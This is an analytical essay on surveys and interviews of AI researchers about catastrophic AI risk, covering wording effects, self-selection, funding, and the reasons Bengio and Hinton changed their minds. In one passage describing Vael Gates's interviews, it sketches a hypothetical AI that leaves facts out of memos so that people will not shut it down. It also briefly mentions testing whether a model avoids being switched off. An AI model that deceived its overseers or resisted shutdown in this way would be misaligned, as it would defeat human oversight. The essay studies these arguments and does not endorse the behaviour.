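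The last column of the first table is evidence against the view that the field dismissed AI risk without looking at it. In 2016, soon after Ng's remark about Mars and seven years before the public statements of 2023, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People do not usually give that high a chance to an idea they think is absurd. In the same year, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI and 12% wanted less. Established researchers also took the risk seriously. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those whose work other researchers had cited more than 10,000 times and 48% of those who had been in their field for twenty years or more.

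The 85% who did not reply might think differently. Researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to take part. The invitation was vague, but anyone who looked up the senders could guess the theme. Still, even if everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation would have answered zero, which is implausible, about one in twelve of the people contacted would have given at least 5%.

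Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used one of these surveys as a warning in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a widely watched talk from 2023. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. That figure comes from the 162 people in the 2022 survey who received that wording. The 149 who received the other wording gave a median of 5%. If few of these people had studied the question, the 10% they typed in a few seconds may reflect a default attitude of worry, and it is no better informed than a colleague dismissing the risk as "nonsense" over lunch.

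The same people could sound both worried and dismissive within a quarter of an hour. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far other people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", down from 59% in 2022. Some researchers may have been thinking of newspaper stories about robot uprisings, and sincerely believed that the public was worried about the wrong things. But this mix of answers is also what one would expect from people with several half-connected thoughts on a subject, some of which come to mind when the question is about extinction and others when it is about the public.

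Researchers answered more consistently when they were given an argument to assess. AI Impacts showed some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, which is close to Ng's view in 2015.

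### Earlier and neighbouring surveys

An older poll points the same way. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that, of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not yet published their arguments, so the scientists could not have drawn on them. They may have drawn on Good's 1965 paper or science fiction.

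Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The average probability given to an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome was 18%, but the groups differed widely. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, a community devoted to building it. It was 8% among the 29 who replied from the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 6% among members of the Greek association for AI. The conference groups knew the organisers personally, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The 8% is the most relevant figure for the mainstream of the field, and it is close to the mean of 9% that AI Impacts obtained from 2,704 people ten years later.

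The exception is the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. The survey went to 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and received 524 replies. It asked most people about a weaker machine than AI Impacts had, one better than the typical paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than all tasks. A less capable machine is less dangerous, so people who read the definition closely should have given a lower number. A group that writes mostly 1s, 2s and 5s could also move from 5% to 2% without much change of mind, so the lower median may not mean that concern dipped between 2016 and 2022.

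Zhang and colleagues also went back to the same people, as Converse had. They wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them. The year by which this group gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecast of the field as a whole moved only from 2058 to 2060. With so few people, the larger shift could easily be chance, and comparing group forecasts can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions. Converse's main lesson was that a public can look steady from one interview to the next while about a third of its members change sides.

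In 2022 a team led by Julian Michael asked researchers on language technology whether they agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, about 5% of those contacted, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These answers may reflect the same opinions as the AI Impacts results, though they sound more sceptical. People who give a catastrophe a 5% chance differ on whether that is enough to call it plausible.

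Sceptics most often cited Etzioni's survey, which he published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had written to 193 senior researchers honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and received 80 replies. His question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

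Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had helped write the 2016 AI Impacts survey, replied with Russell in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be a threat, and the argument for concern does not depend on its coming soon. A researcher who expected it in thirty years and was frightened of it would have ticked "more than 25 years" and been counted among the 92.5%. The AI Impacts survey, from the same summer, supports their objection. Its respondents estimated an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

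Another weakness of Etzioni's question was that it named Bostrom. At least one of the fellows called him a professional scaremonger in the comments. A respondent who disliked Bostrom's book, or had only heard of it, may have reacted to his name, as Americans reacted to Clinton's. Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid this kind of reaction in their own questionnaire by making up the term "high-level machine intelligence", because they expected phrases like "singularity" to make people think of particular groups and opinions.

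### Doctors, and a million-fold difference

All of this assumes that a question's wording has little effect on people with formed opinions, but an experiment on doctors casts doubt on that. Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Others read the same results as deaths, with 10 during the operation, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. The figures for radiation came in the same two forms. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but fewer patients are alive after five years.

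The two descriptions contain identical facts, but the wording affected the choices of patients, students and the 424 physicians who took part. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery when they read about survival, compared with 50% when they read about deaths.

McNeil and colleagues found a large framing effect among physicians choosing a treatment for lung cancer. Doctors know what surgery is and weigh its risks all the time, so such an effect does not prove that people are ignorant of a subject. But most of these physicians would not have been lung-cancer specialists, and they were making a quick choice about a case on paper. A chest surgeon who had studied the trials and argued about them with colleagues might have chosen the same treatment under either wording. The experiment shows that general expertise gives little protection against framing effects, but it leaves open whether having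 considered the particular question does.

Similarly, in the 2016 AI survey, Grace and colleagues found that every forecast depended on whether they asked for dates or probabilities, including forecasts about narrow skills that some respondents were working on at the time. They noted that psychologists had already documented this effect in other kinds of forecasting. If people who build translation systems give different dates for good machine translation depending on how the question is worded, the effect can't be unique to questions that nobody has studied. Much of it probably comes from the difficulty of turning a vague expectation into a number.

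Wording affects answers more when the probabilities are very small. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some typed a percentage, while others first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. The second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

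People who had never thought about the question evidently used "5%" to mean something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and would have written a far smaller number if examples on the form had made such numbers seem normal. AI researchers also gave a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' quantitative training may have protected them to some degree. This is plausible, but their respondents also rated a part as more likely than the whole that included it, and some gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. Until somebody gives AI researchers the same examples of unlikely events, it is hard to say whether their 5% would become 3% or one in a hundred thousand.

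### What a change of wording can reveal

A framing effect is weaker evidence that a group has not considered a question if such effects are also common among groups that have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewording moves the answers of 90% of groups that have never considered a question and 60% of groups that have. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a group had not considered its question should raise that to 60% after seeing its answers move. If rewording moved the answers of only 10% of groups that had considered a question, the estimate should rise to 90%. The cases of the doctors and the translation researchers suggest that the true rate for such groups is nearer 60% than 10%, at least where the answer has to be a number.

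Answers that stay steady across wordings prove even less. When half a group reads one wording and half reads another, the comparison shows only the net change. The extra four people in a hundred who gave extinction at least a 10% chance could be four who moved up, or twenty-four who would have moved up and twenty who would have moved down. People can also hold a default attitude very firmly. The strangers who think that a heavy ball falls much faster than a light one would say so under any wording. So a test that detects people making up an answer as they go will miss those who absorbed one long ago and never examined it.

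The experiments show that the survey cannot support an argument that depends on researchers expecting full automation by 2047 rather than 2116, because it produced both dates. It also cannot support one that depends on 10% rather than 5%. The broad judgement is more reliable, since in every round and under every wording, most of the researchers who replied considered AI catastrophe far from likely but did not put its probability at zero. Most of them spent a minute or so on the question, and their opinion differed from the one Etzioni attributed to them.

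A better test would take little work, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023 with the wording that each person received. If the wording moved the date forecasts of people who had thought "a great deal" about the subject much less than everyone else's, then wording effects are a sign of unformed opinions, but if it moved both equally, they are not. The researchers' forecasts for laundry, translation and computer games could serve as a comparison, since some of them certainly had opinions on those subjects before the survey.

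## Whether study produces concern or concern produces study

AI Impacts asked its respondents how much thought they had given to smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought more tended to be more worried. People who take AI catastrophe seriously often make an argument out of findings like this:

1. The people who have studied the risk most closely think it is serious.
2. Studying a question makes people better at judging it.
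3. So the risk is probably serious.

A patient who trusts a cardiologist over a dentist about her heart is deferring to the person who has studied the question. The same reasoning fits the complaint that the sceptics never examined the risk. If most of a field has only a default attitude, an outsider might as well ask the few who did examine it.

But the argument works equally well for homeopathy. Nearly all the people who have studied homeopathic remedies the longest believe in them, because hardly anyone else would spend years on the subject. A link between study and belief can mean that study taught people something, or that believers were more likely to study.

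### How strong the link is

In an appendix, Grace and colleagues compare the 1,113 people who had given the social impacts of such machines "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought with the 621 who had given them little. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The shares giving an extremely good outcome a probability above 10% were 41% and 68%, respectively.

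The 71% is probably a mistake. Another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups, and a group's median can't be 5% if 71% of its members gave more than 10%. The percentages also don't fit the survey's total. If they were right, about 1,000 people in the two groups gave more than 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the whole survey gave 10% or more. That would leave fewer than 30 from the roughly 970 people who had thought a middling amount, or 3% of that group, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

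The answers to the separate question about human extinction look more reliable. The median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little, a real difference but not a large one. Where respondents took their first degree made as much difference, with a median of 10% for those who studied in Asia and 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already concerns them.

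Field asked about knowledge more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and how far they agreed with statements about AI. For instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew no more, and 21% knew it fairly well or well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field's abstract reports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which understates the experts' familiarity with it.

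Whether respondents knew the term is also a poor measure of whether they knew the idea. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so some of them evidently accepted much of the thesis without recognising its name. People also forget or never learn terms from their own subject. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, though these are a standard topic in machine-learning textbooks.

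People who knew more about instrumental convergence agreed less that the risks of AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.4. Other comparisons showed the same pattern. Among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight well (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

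A handful of people may have produced most of this correlation. Field's survey included some AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that paid for it. All of his published averages for them are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

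Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, that everyone else averaged about 1.1, and that familiarity was unrelated to opinion among everyone else. The seven would still give the whole sample a correlation of about −0.2, because they are far from the others on both measures. Field does not report the correlation without the seven. If it is close to zero, his result shows only that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI.

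### Concern without any learning

People who have studied a risk can be far more worried about it than those who haven't, even if studying it changed nobody's mind. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are already worried about AI catastrophe. Half of the worried researchers read the literature on it because they care about the subject, while only 45 of the other 900 do. Then 50 of the 95 readers are worried (53%), compared with 50 of the 905 non-readers (5.5%).

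A pollster who surveyed this field would find that readers were nearly ten times as likely to be worried as non-readers. The general rule is

odds of worry among readers = odds of worry in the whole field × (share of the worried who read / share of the others who read).

The odds that a researcher in the whole field is worried are 100 to 900. Worried researchers are ten times as likely as the others to read about the risk (50% against 5%), so the odds among readers are 10 to 9, which means about 53% of readers are worried.

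The pollster could not tell whether reading made people more worried or less. Suppose the literature is so weak that it reassures ten of the fifty worried readers and alarms nobody. Then 40 of the 95 readers are worried, or 42%, still far above the 5.5% among non-readers. Study reduces concern in this hypothetical field, but anyone who assumed that the link in the survey was causal would conclude the opposite.

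Suppose instead that 95 researchers read the literature for reasons unrelated to their opinions, and that it convinces half of those who were not worried before. About 55% of the readers end up worried, compared with 10% of the non-readers. These results look much like those from the field in which nobody learned anything, so a single survey can't show whether the literature persuaded anyone.

### Who enters, who leaves and who gets paid

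Selection can happen at several stages, and detecting it at each stage takes different evidence. The simplest kind is in who takes up a subject. Early AI safety researchers mostly joined because they were already worried, and a public audience shows how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts extinction question to people who had come to hear about the subject. Before anyone had spoken, their average probability was about 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers in 2023, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and also mentions changes to the question, the switch from free answers to ranges, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Some of the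 audience may have studied the subject beforehand, but study is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

People can also take up AI risk because the conclusion flatters them. In *three biases that made me believe in ai risk*, a writer skilled in mathematics and computer science describes having work that already brought money, enjoyment and respect, but lacked the cosmic significance that AI risk seemed to offer. This is one person's account, and a flattering belief can still be true. But it suggests why the argument might appeal more to programmers than to nurses, who don't need a theory about the future to feel that their work saves lives.

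People who stop studying an argument are harder to observe than those who continue. The economist Philip Trammell discussed this problem in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019). Someone who finds the opening of a long argument implausible usually stops reading, so those who reach the end are mostly people it persuaded along the way. Suppose 1,000 people start a four-chapter book, and after each chapter 30% of the remaining readers decide it is wrong and stop reading. About 240 finish, and all of them accept the conclusion. An admirer could truthfully say that everyone who finished the book agrees with it, though 76% of those who started found a step they did not believe.

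Some of the 760 may have been hasty, because a later chapter might have answered their objection. Others may have found a fatal flaw in the first chapter and had no reason to read the rest. Saying that none of them engaged with the argument would assume that the book is right.

Selection also happens through careers. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small will probably move to another job and then appear in surveys as an ordinary engineer. The remaining safety researchers become more unanimous, even if none of them changes their mind.

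Funding also matters. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the AI Impacts surveys, are both major funders of work to reduce the risk from AI, so they have an obvious reason to support people who think there is a risk to reduce. A researcher who wanted to spend five years showing that there is hardly any would have had fewer places to apply. This doesn't make the surveys dishonest, and Grace and colleagues published plenty that an advocate would rather leave out, such as the 69-year gap between their two forecasts. Open Philanthropy has also paid for opposing arguments. In 2023 it ran an essay contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. One top prize went to an essay arguing from low interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to a criticism of an analogy with evolution that some pessimists rely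 on. But each prize rewarded a single essay and did not provide the long-term support that a grant can.

### Which arguments people find

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that selection also acts on the arguments themselves. His post *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* objected to people who thought catastrophe nearly certain. He observed that an intelligent community had spent years looking for reasons to think advanced AI would be dangerous, and that no comparable community had spent the same effort looking for reasons to think it would not. Sempere still considered the risk important, but he distrusted long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts and thought that social pressures inside the community made its confidence less informative.

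Suppose there are twenty good arguments on each side of a question, and one person needs a year to find each one. The worried side puts in fifteen years of work and the sceptics put in two. A newcomer with no prior opinion who reads everything then finds fifteen arguments for worry and two against. She will probably come away worried, although the full set is evenly balanced.

Study did change the newcomer's mind here, so asking whether she was worried beforehand would not reveal the problem. Studying a question makes people better at judging it when the available literature is a fair sample of the arguments, and her reading list was not. If she knew how much effort each side had spent, she could correct for the difference by comparing how many arguments each had found per year of looking. In this example both found one a year.

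Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) confirm part of Sempere's description, noting that scepticism about existential risk from AI appears widely in the popular media but has received little rigorous treatment. The criticism published before 2023 fits their account, since most of it came in interviews and newspaper essays that ignored the main argument.

But the count of arguments may mislead in the other direction. If fifteen arguments share a false premise, one good objection can defeat them all, so a few sceptics could in principle have been enough. Worried people also have reasons to look for flaws, because they want to know which dangers to work on. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, published a long list of counterarguments to the basic case in 2022. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who took the risks of AI seriously, had spent several years before that criticising the arguments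 of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Grace's and Garfinkel's work is better than most of what the outside critics wrote. It weakens Sempere's complaint but does not remove it, because a few people checking their own side's reasoning part-time are not an opposing research programme.

### Philosophers of religion and climate scientists

The same pattern can arise in very different ways, as two other fields show. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers at leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking world. Of the 931 who replied, about 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism and about 15% theism. Among the 47 who specialised in the philosophy of religion, 34 were theists and 9 were atheists. If study makes judgement more reliable, this seems to be a strong argument for the existence of God.

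Selection could explain these numbers. About 136 of the philosophers were theists, and 34 of those (a quarter) were specialists, compared with 9 of the roughly 680 atheists (about one in 75). For selection alone to explain the difference, theists would have to be about nineteen times as likely as atheists to take up the subject. That is plausible, since a person who thinks there is no God has little reason to spend a career on the question. The philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen their field, and many gave their faith as a reason.

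Climate specialists also agree with one another more than scientists in neighbouring fields do. In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82% said yes. Among climate scientists who mostly published on climate change, 75 of 77 did. The lowest figure was 47%, among economic geologists, who study deposits of minerals and fuels.

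Few people think that selection explains the agreement among climate scientists, and there are good reasons to treat them differently from philosophers of religion, who usually had a view about God before reading any philosophy. Many climate scientists started with an interest in oceans, ice or weather, often before warming was a public issue, so their opinion about its cause did not bring them into the field. The question attracted some later recruits, but most of the agreement already existed by then.

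Opinion in climate science also followed measurements. In 1981 James Hansen and colleagues predicted that warming from carbon dioxide would stand out from natural variation by the end of the century, and it did. Even if Hansen had been seeing what he wanted to see in 1981, that would not explain the thermometer readings of the following decades. Neither philosophers of religion nor their opponents have such results to point to.

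People with the opposite inclination also reached the same answer. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted the temperature records and assembled a team to reanalyse them. Part of the money came from a foundation set up by the industrialist Charles Koch, a well-known backer of groups opposed to climate policy. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans were almost entirely the cause. One convert proves little, since every movement has some, but Muller is better evidence than most because he set out to check a particular weakness and one of his funders would probably have preferred another result.

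On most of these points the study of AI catastrophe looks more like the philosophy of religion. The question draws people to the field, and in Field's sample the safety researchers' views differ greatly from everyone else's. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in advance, although researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems, such as whether a trained model tries to avoid being switched off. But the 9% and 5% medians in the AI Impacts survey come from people who had published in mainstream conferences, few of whom had entered the field because of the risk. The difference between the medians is small, which is closer to what Doran and Zimmerman saw among ordinary researchers. One could still object that the worried researchers had simply thought about the risk more.

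### Selection among the sceptics

Defenders of the worried researchers can fairly reply that machine-learning researchers also chose their field. Someone who thought that advanced AI might kill everyone would have a reason not to help build it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 talented students think AI might be catastrophic, and that 10% of these and 50% of the others go into machine learning. The field gains 30 worried recruits and 350 unworried ones, so 8% of the recruits are worried, compared with 30% of the students. Nobody in this example has studied the risk, so the difference comes entirely from who joined the field.

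Careers do not follow this model closely, because worry about AI draws some people into the field. Shane Legg, who helped found DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Others have joined AI companies in the hope of making the technology safer.

Employers could matter more than the choice of field, since a company that sells AI has reason to prefer staff who think it is safe. The surveys show little sign of this. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for human extinction among both academics and people in industry. Field's industry respondents, apparently only fourteen people, agreed slightly more than his academics that the risks are overstated, but the difference is smaller than its standard error. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey as among non-respondents, so those with the strongest commercial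 outlook may be missing. Comparing the two groups also can't reveal the effect of an interest they share. Professors whose grants, students and consulting depend on AI's popularity have something to lose if the public comes to fear it, and safety researchers have something to lose if that fear fades.

An argument for scepticism can take the same form as the argument for worry. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning than the others. One could argue that the people who know most about how AI works are the least worried, that this knowledge improves their judgement about AI, and that the risk is therefore probably small. Anyone who rejects this argument because machine-learning experts are self-selected should reject the argument for worry on the same ground, unless they can show that self-selection is weaker among people who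 have studied the risk.

The two biases might be of very different sizes, so we can't assume that they cancel and the truth lies halfway. The most useful opinions would come from people who studied the question for reasons unrelated to their view of it. Forecasters with good records are one such group. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters and several kinds of specialist for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among the superforecasters, 3% among the AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

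This is some evidence that people who come to the subject for reasons other than worry do not become as worried as the specialists. But the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where expecting little to change works well. They also had many other risks to consider in the same tournament, so they had studied AI much less than the specialists had.

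### Data that would settle it

Researchers may become concerned by studying the risk, or they may study it because they were already concerned. Most of the evidence that could distinguish these explanations is cheap to collect, and nearly all of it requires asking the same people more than once.

- **Opinions from before people start reading.** Courses and fellowships on AI safety could ask every applicant for a probability, then ask again a year later, including those they turned down. If study produces concern, calm readers should become worried more often than worried readers become calm. In the field of 1,000 described above, nobody would move.
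- **The views of people who left.** Someone would need to trace those who gave up the literature or quit a safety job, and ask whether they had found a flaw, got bored or needed the money. It would help to know how far they had read, since a reader who stopped at a step that the book later defends differs from one who stopped at a real mistake.
- **Reading that people did not choose.** A university that makes a course on AI risk compulsory creates a group of readers whose worry did not bring them there. An experimenter can do the same by drawing lots. Suppose 400 researchers read the arguments and the best replies to them and 400 read something else, and 20% of the readers end up worried against 10% of the others. That difference would be four times its standard error.
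- **Tests of knowledge.** People who rate their own familiarity may be reporting confidence. A short test could ask them to state the argument and the strongest objection to it, which would also show whether the worried know the sceptics' case any better than the sceptics know theirs.
- **The figures that already exist.** Anyone could use the published AI Impacts answers to find out which of the two conflicting tables is right. Field could report his correlation without the safety researchers, which would take a few minutes.

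None of this would correct for an imbalance in the arguments themselves, because everyone in the experiment would read the same uneven literature. Somebody would have to correct that imbalance by paying capable people to spend years looking for reasons why advanced AI would not be dangerous, and paying them the same whether or not they found any.

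## What interviews and changes of mind reveal about earlier opinion

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Gates presented them with the arguments about AI risk and followed up months later. An interview can show things that a questionnaire can't, such as whether someone has heard an argument before and how they respond when the interviewer answers their objection.

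### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates wrote to people who had papers at the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences and offered to pay them for a 40- to 60-minute interview on Zoom. In a talk at Stanford in June, Gates (2022) said the email did not mention the risks of advanced AI, so as not to bias the sample. Ninety-two of the 97 interviewees came from the conferences. Gates picked the other five, mostly senior researchers, because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful.

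The project's website, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly selected. Only the people Gates wrote to can have been randomly selected, because usually fewer than one in twenty replied. Gates thought those who replied were friendly people who liked talking about their work, wanted to help or wanted the money. Thirty-eight of the 97 were doctoral students, and 87 were men. But few of them can have volunteered because they were worried about AI catastrophe, so the sample avoids the selection effect that spoils most other evidence on the subject.

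Gates usually began with general questions about the benefits and risks of AI, then asked what the world would look like in fifty years. Most interviewees had never thought that far ahead. Gates then asked when machines would be able to do any job, including running a company, and used an imaginary AI chief executive to explain the arguments for worrying about AI. To illustrate the alignment problem, Gates imagined telling this machine to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to write those instructions as mathematics.

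To illustrate instrumental convergence, Gates described a machine that notices its plans fail because people shut it down. If people decide whether to approve each plan by reading a one-page memo, the machine could leave out anything that would make them refuse. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of each argument and often argued back when they rejected it.

### How much they already knew

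About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Gates said that those who had heard of alignment couldn't necessarily define it, and that "very few people knew the details" of the arguments. This is the most direct evidence that most of the field had not considered the risk by early 2022.

One reader drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same project. Gates had published eleven of the transcripts, and the reader commented on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that many researchers were well aware of the arguments and many had read at least part of *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the next fifty years or heard of alignment, but that the five hand-picked researchers had thought about it "uncommonly much". Those five accounted for nearly half of the published transcripts but only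 a twentieth of all the interviews.

David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, was one of the researchers who had examined the risk of catastrophe. Asked about risks in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he mentioned reading Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, who have described how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. He expected that by the time people realised machines were making most of the important decisions, they would have too much to lose by switching them off. He compared humanity's prospects to those of monkeys, who have no say in what people do with their jungle. But he reached a somewhat different conclusion from Christiano and Critch. His main worry was that governments would use AI to mislead people and keep power permanently, which he thought could happen even without AI.

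Having heard of alignment made little difference to whether people accepted the argument about it. About 25 of the 40 who had heard of it found the argument valid at some point, and so did 30 of the roughly 56 who had not.

### Agreement and objections

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Similarly, 55 of 91 people accepted instrumental convergence, 51 rejected it, and at least 15 did both. Thirty people said at some point that machines would never reach general intelligence, and nine of these also gave a date for it. Some of them may have been thinking aloud. But two of the nine said both "never" and "within fifty years" in the same hour, which a researcher who had settled the question would be unlikely to do.

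Many of those who rejected the alignment argument thought that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, or would test systems and fix them before release. Others said that people don't share one another's goals either, and society survives. Gates answered that most people have little power, and that humans resemble one another far more than they would resemble a machine. Those who objected to instrumental convergence mostly said that nobody would design a system's objective that way, or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than the risks described by either argument.

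Some of these objections are good. LeCun had relied on safeguards and sensible objectives in his 2019 argument with Russell. A few researchers said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer, and Gates sympathised, since someone worrying about AI in the 1950s could not have known about deep learning. But Gates found that the conference authors had generally thought their arguments through less carefully than the five hand-picked researchers. Their scepticism might have been correct, but most of them were working out their reasons during the interview.

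Field later transcribed 42 of these conversations, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into the statements in his survey. In that survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Many respondents were therefore agreeing with objections that other researchers had raised in conversation, often to an argument those researchers had just heard, and agreeing with an objection takes less thought than coming up with one.

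### What the interviews changed

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) reports asking interviewees whether the interview had changed their mind on anything. Of the 58 who answered, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is too high for the whole group. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the figure would be 25%.

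In July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new at work because of it. People who had reported a change of mind during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect, so they had probably not reported the change just to be polite.

However, Gates did not ask which way interviewees' beliefs had moved, so a sceptic who came away with better reasons for scepticism could truthfully say that the interview had a lasting effect. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others.

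Gates was not a neutral interviewer either. Gates thought there was a very good chance of dying early because of AI, and compared the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship between two people affects how open they are, whatever the merits of the arguments. In *AI Safety* (2024), a researcher describes a similar conversation two years later. The researcher admitted to "pretty minimal exposure" to the arguments beforehand, remained sceptical afterwards, and asked the interviewers for something to read.

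### Bengio and Hinton explain themselves

In 2023 Bengio warned that AI might destroy humanity, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and LeCun. A change of mind is evidence that an expert's earlier opinion was unconsidered only if the expert admits to not having examined the question, because someone who changes their mind in response to new results may have considered it carefully before. The two warnings therefore don't prove that experts had not been paying attention, though people often cite them as proof.

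Bengio gave two explanations for his change of mind. In October 2023 he told Susan D'Agostino of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might endanger humanity, and that he had probably not wanted to think much about it. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he published on his website that August, discusses the same difficulty. The other explanation, which he emphasised in written testimony to the US Senate in July, was that events had surprised him. He had expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but after seeing the latest language models he thought it might take between a few years and two decades.

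His statements at the time suggest that he knew more than his later account implies. In January 2016 he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview headlined *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that people greatly overestimated the field's progress. That was an opinion about timing, not about whether a superhuman machine would be safe. By 2019 he had endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible* on its cover as essential reading, and he had pressed LeCun on Facebook to answer Russell's coffee example. So he had read the argument and could state it well, but he had not acted on it. His admission is better evidence that a researcher can understand a risk and set it aside than that he had never examined it.

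Hinton's explanation for changing his mind was almost entirely about new evidence. In May 2023, as he left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain. Identical copies of a model can also learn different things and share them immediately, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

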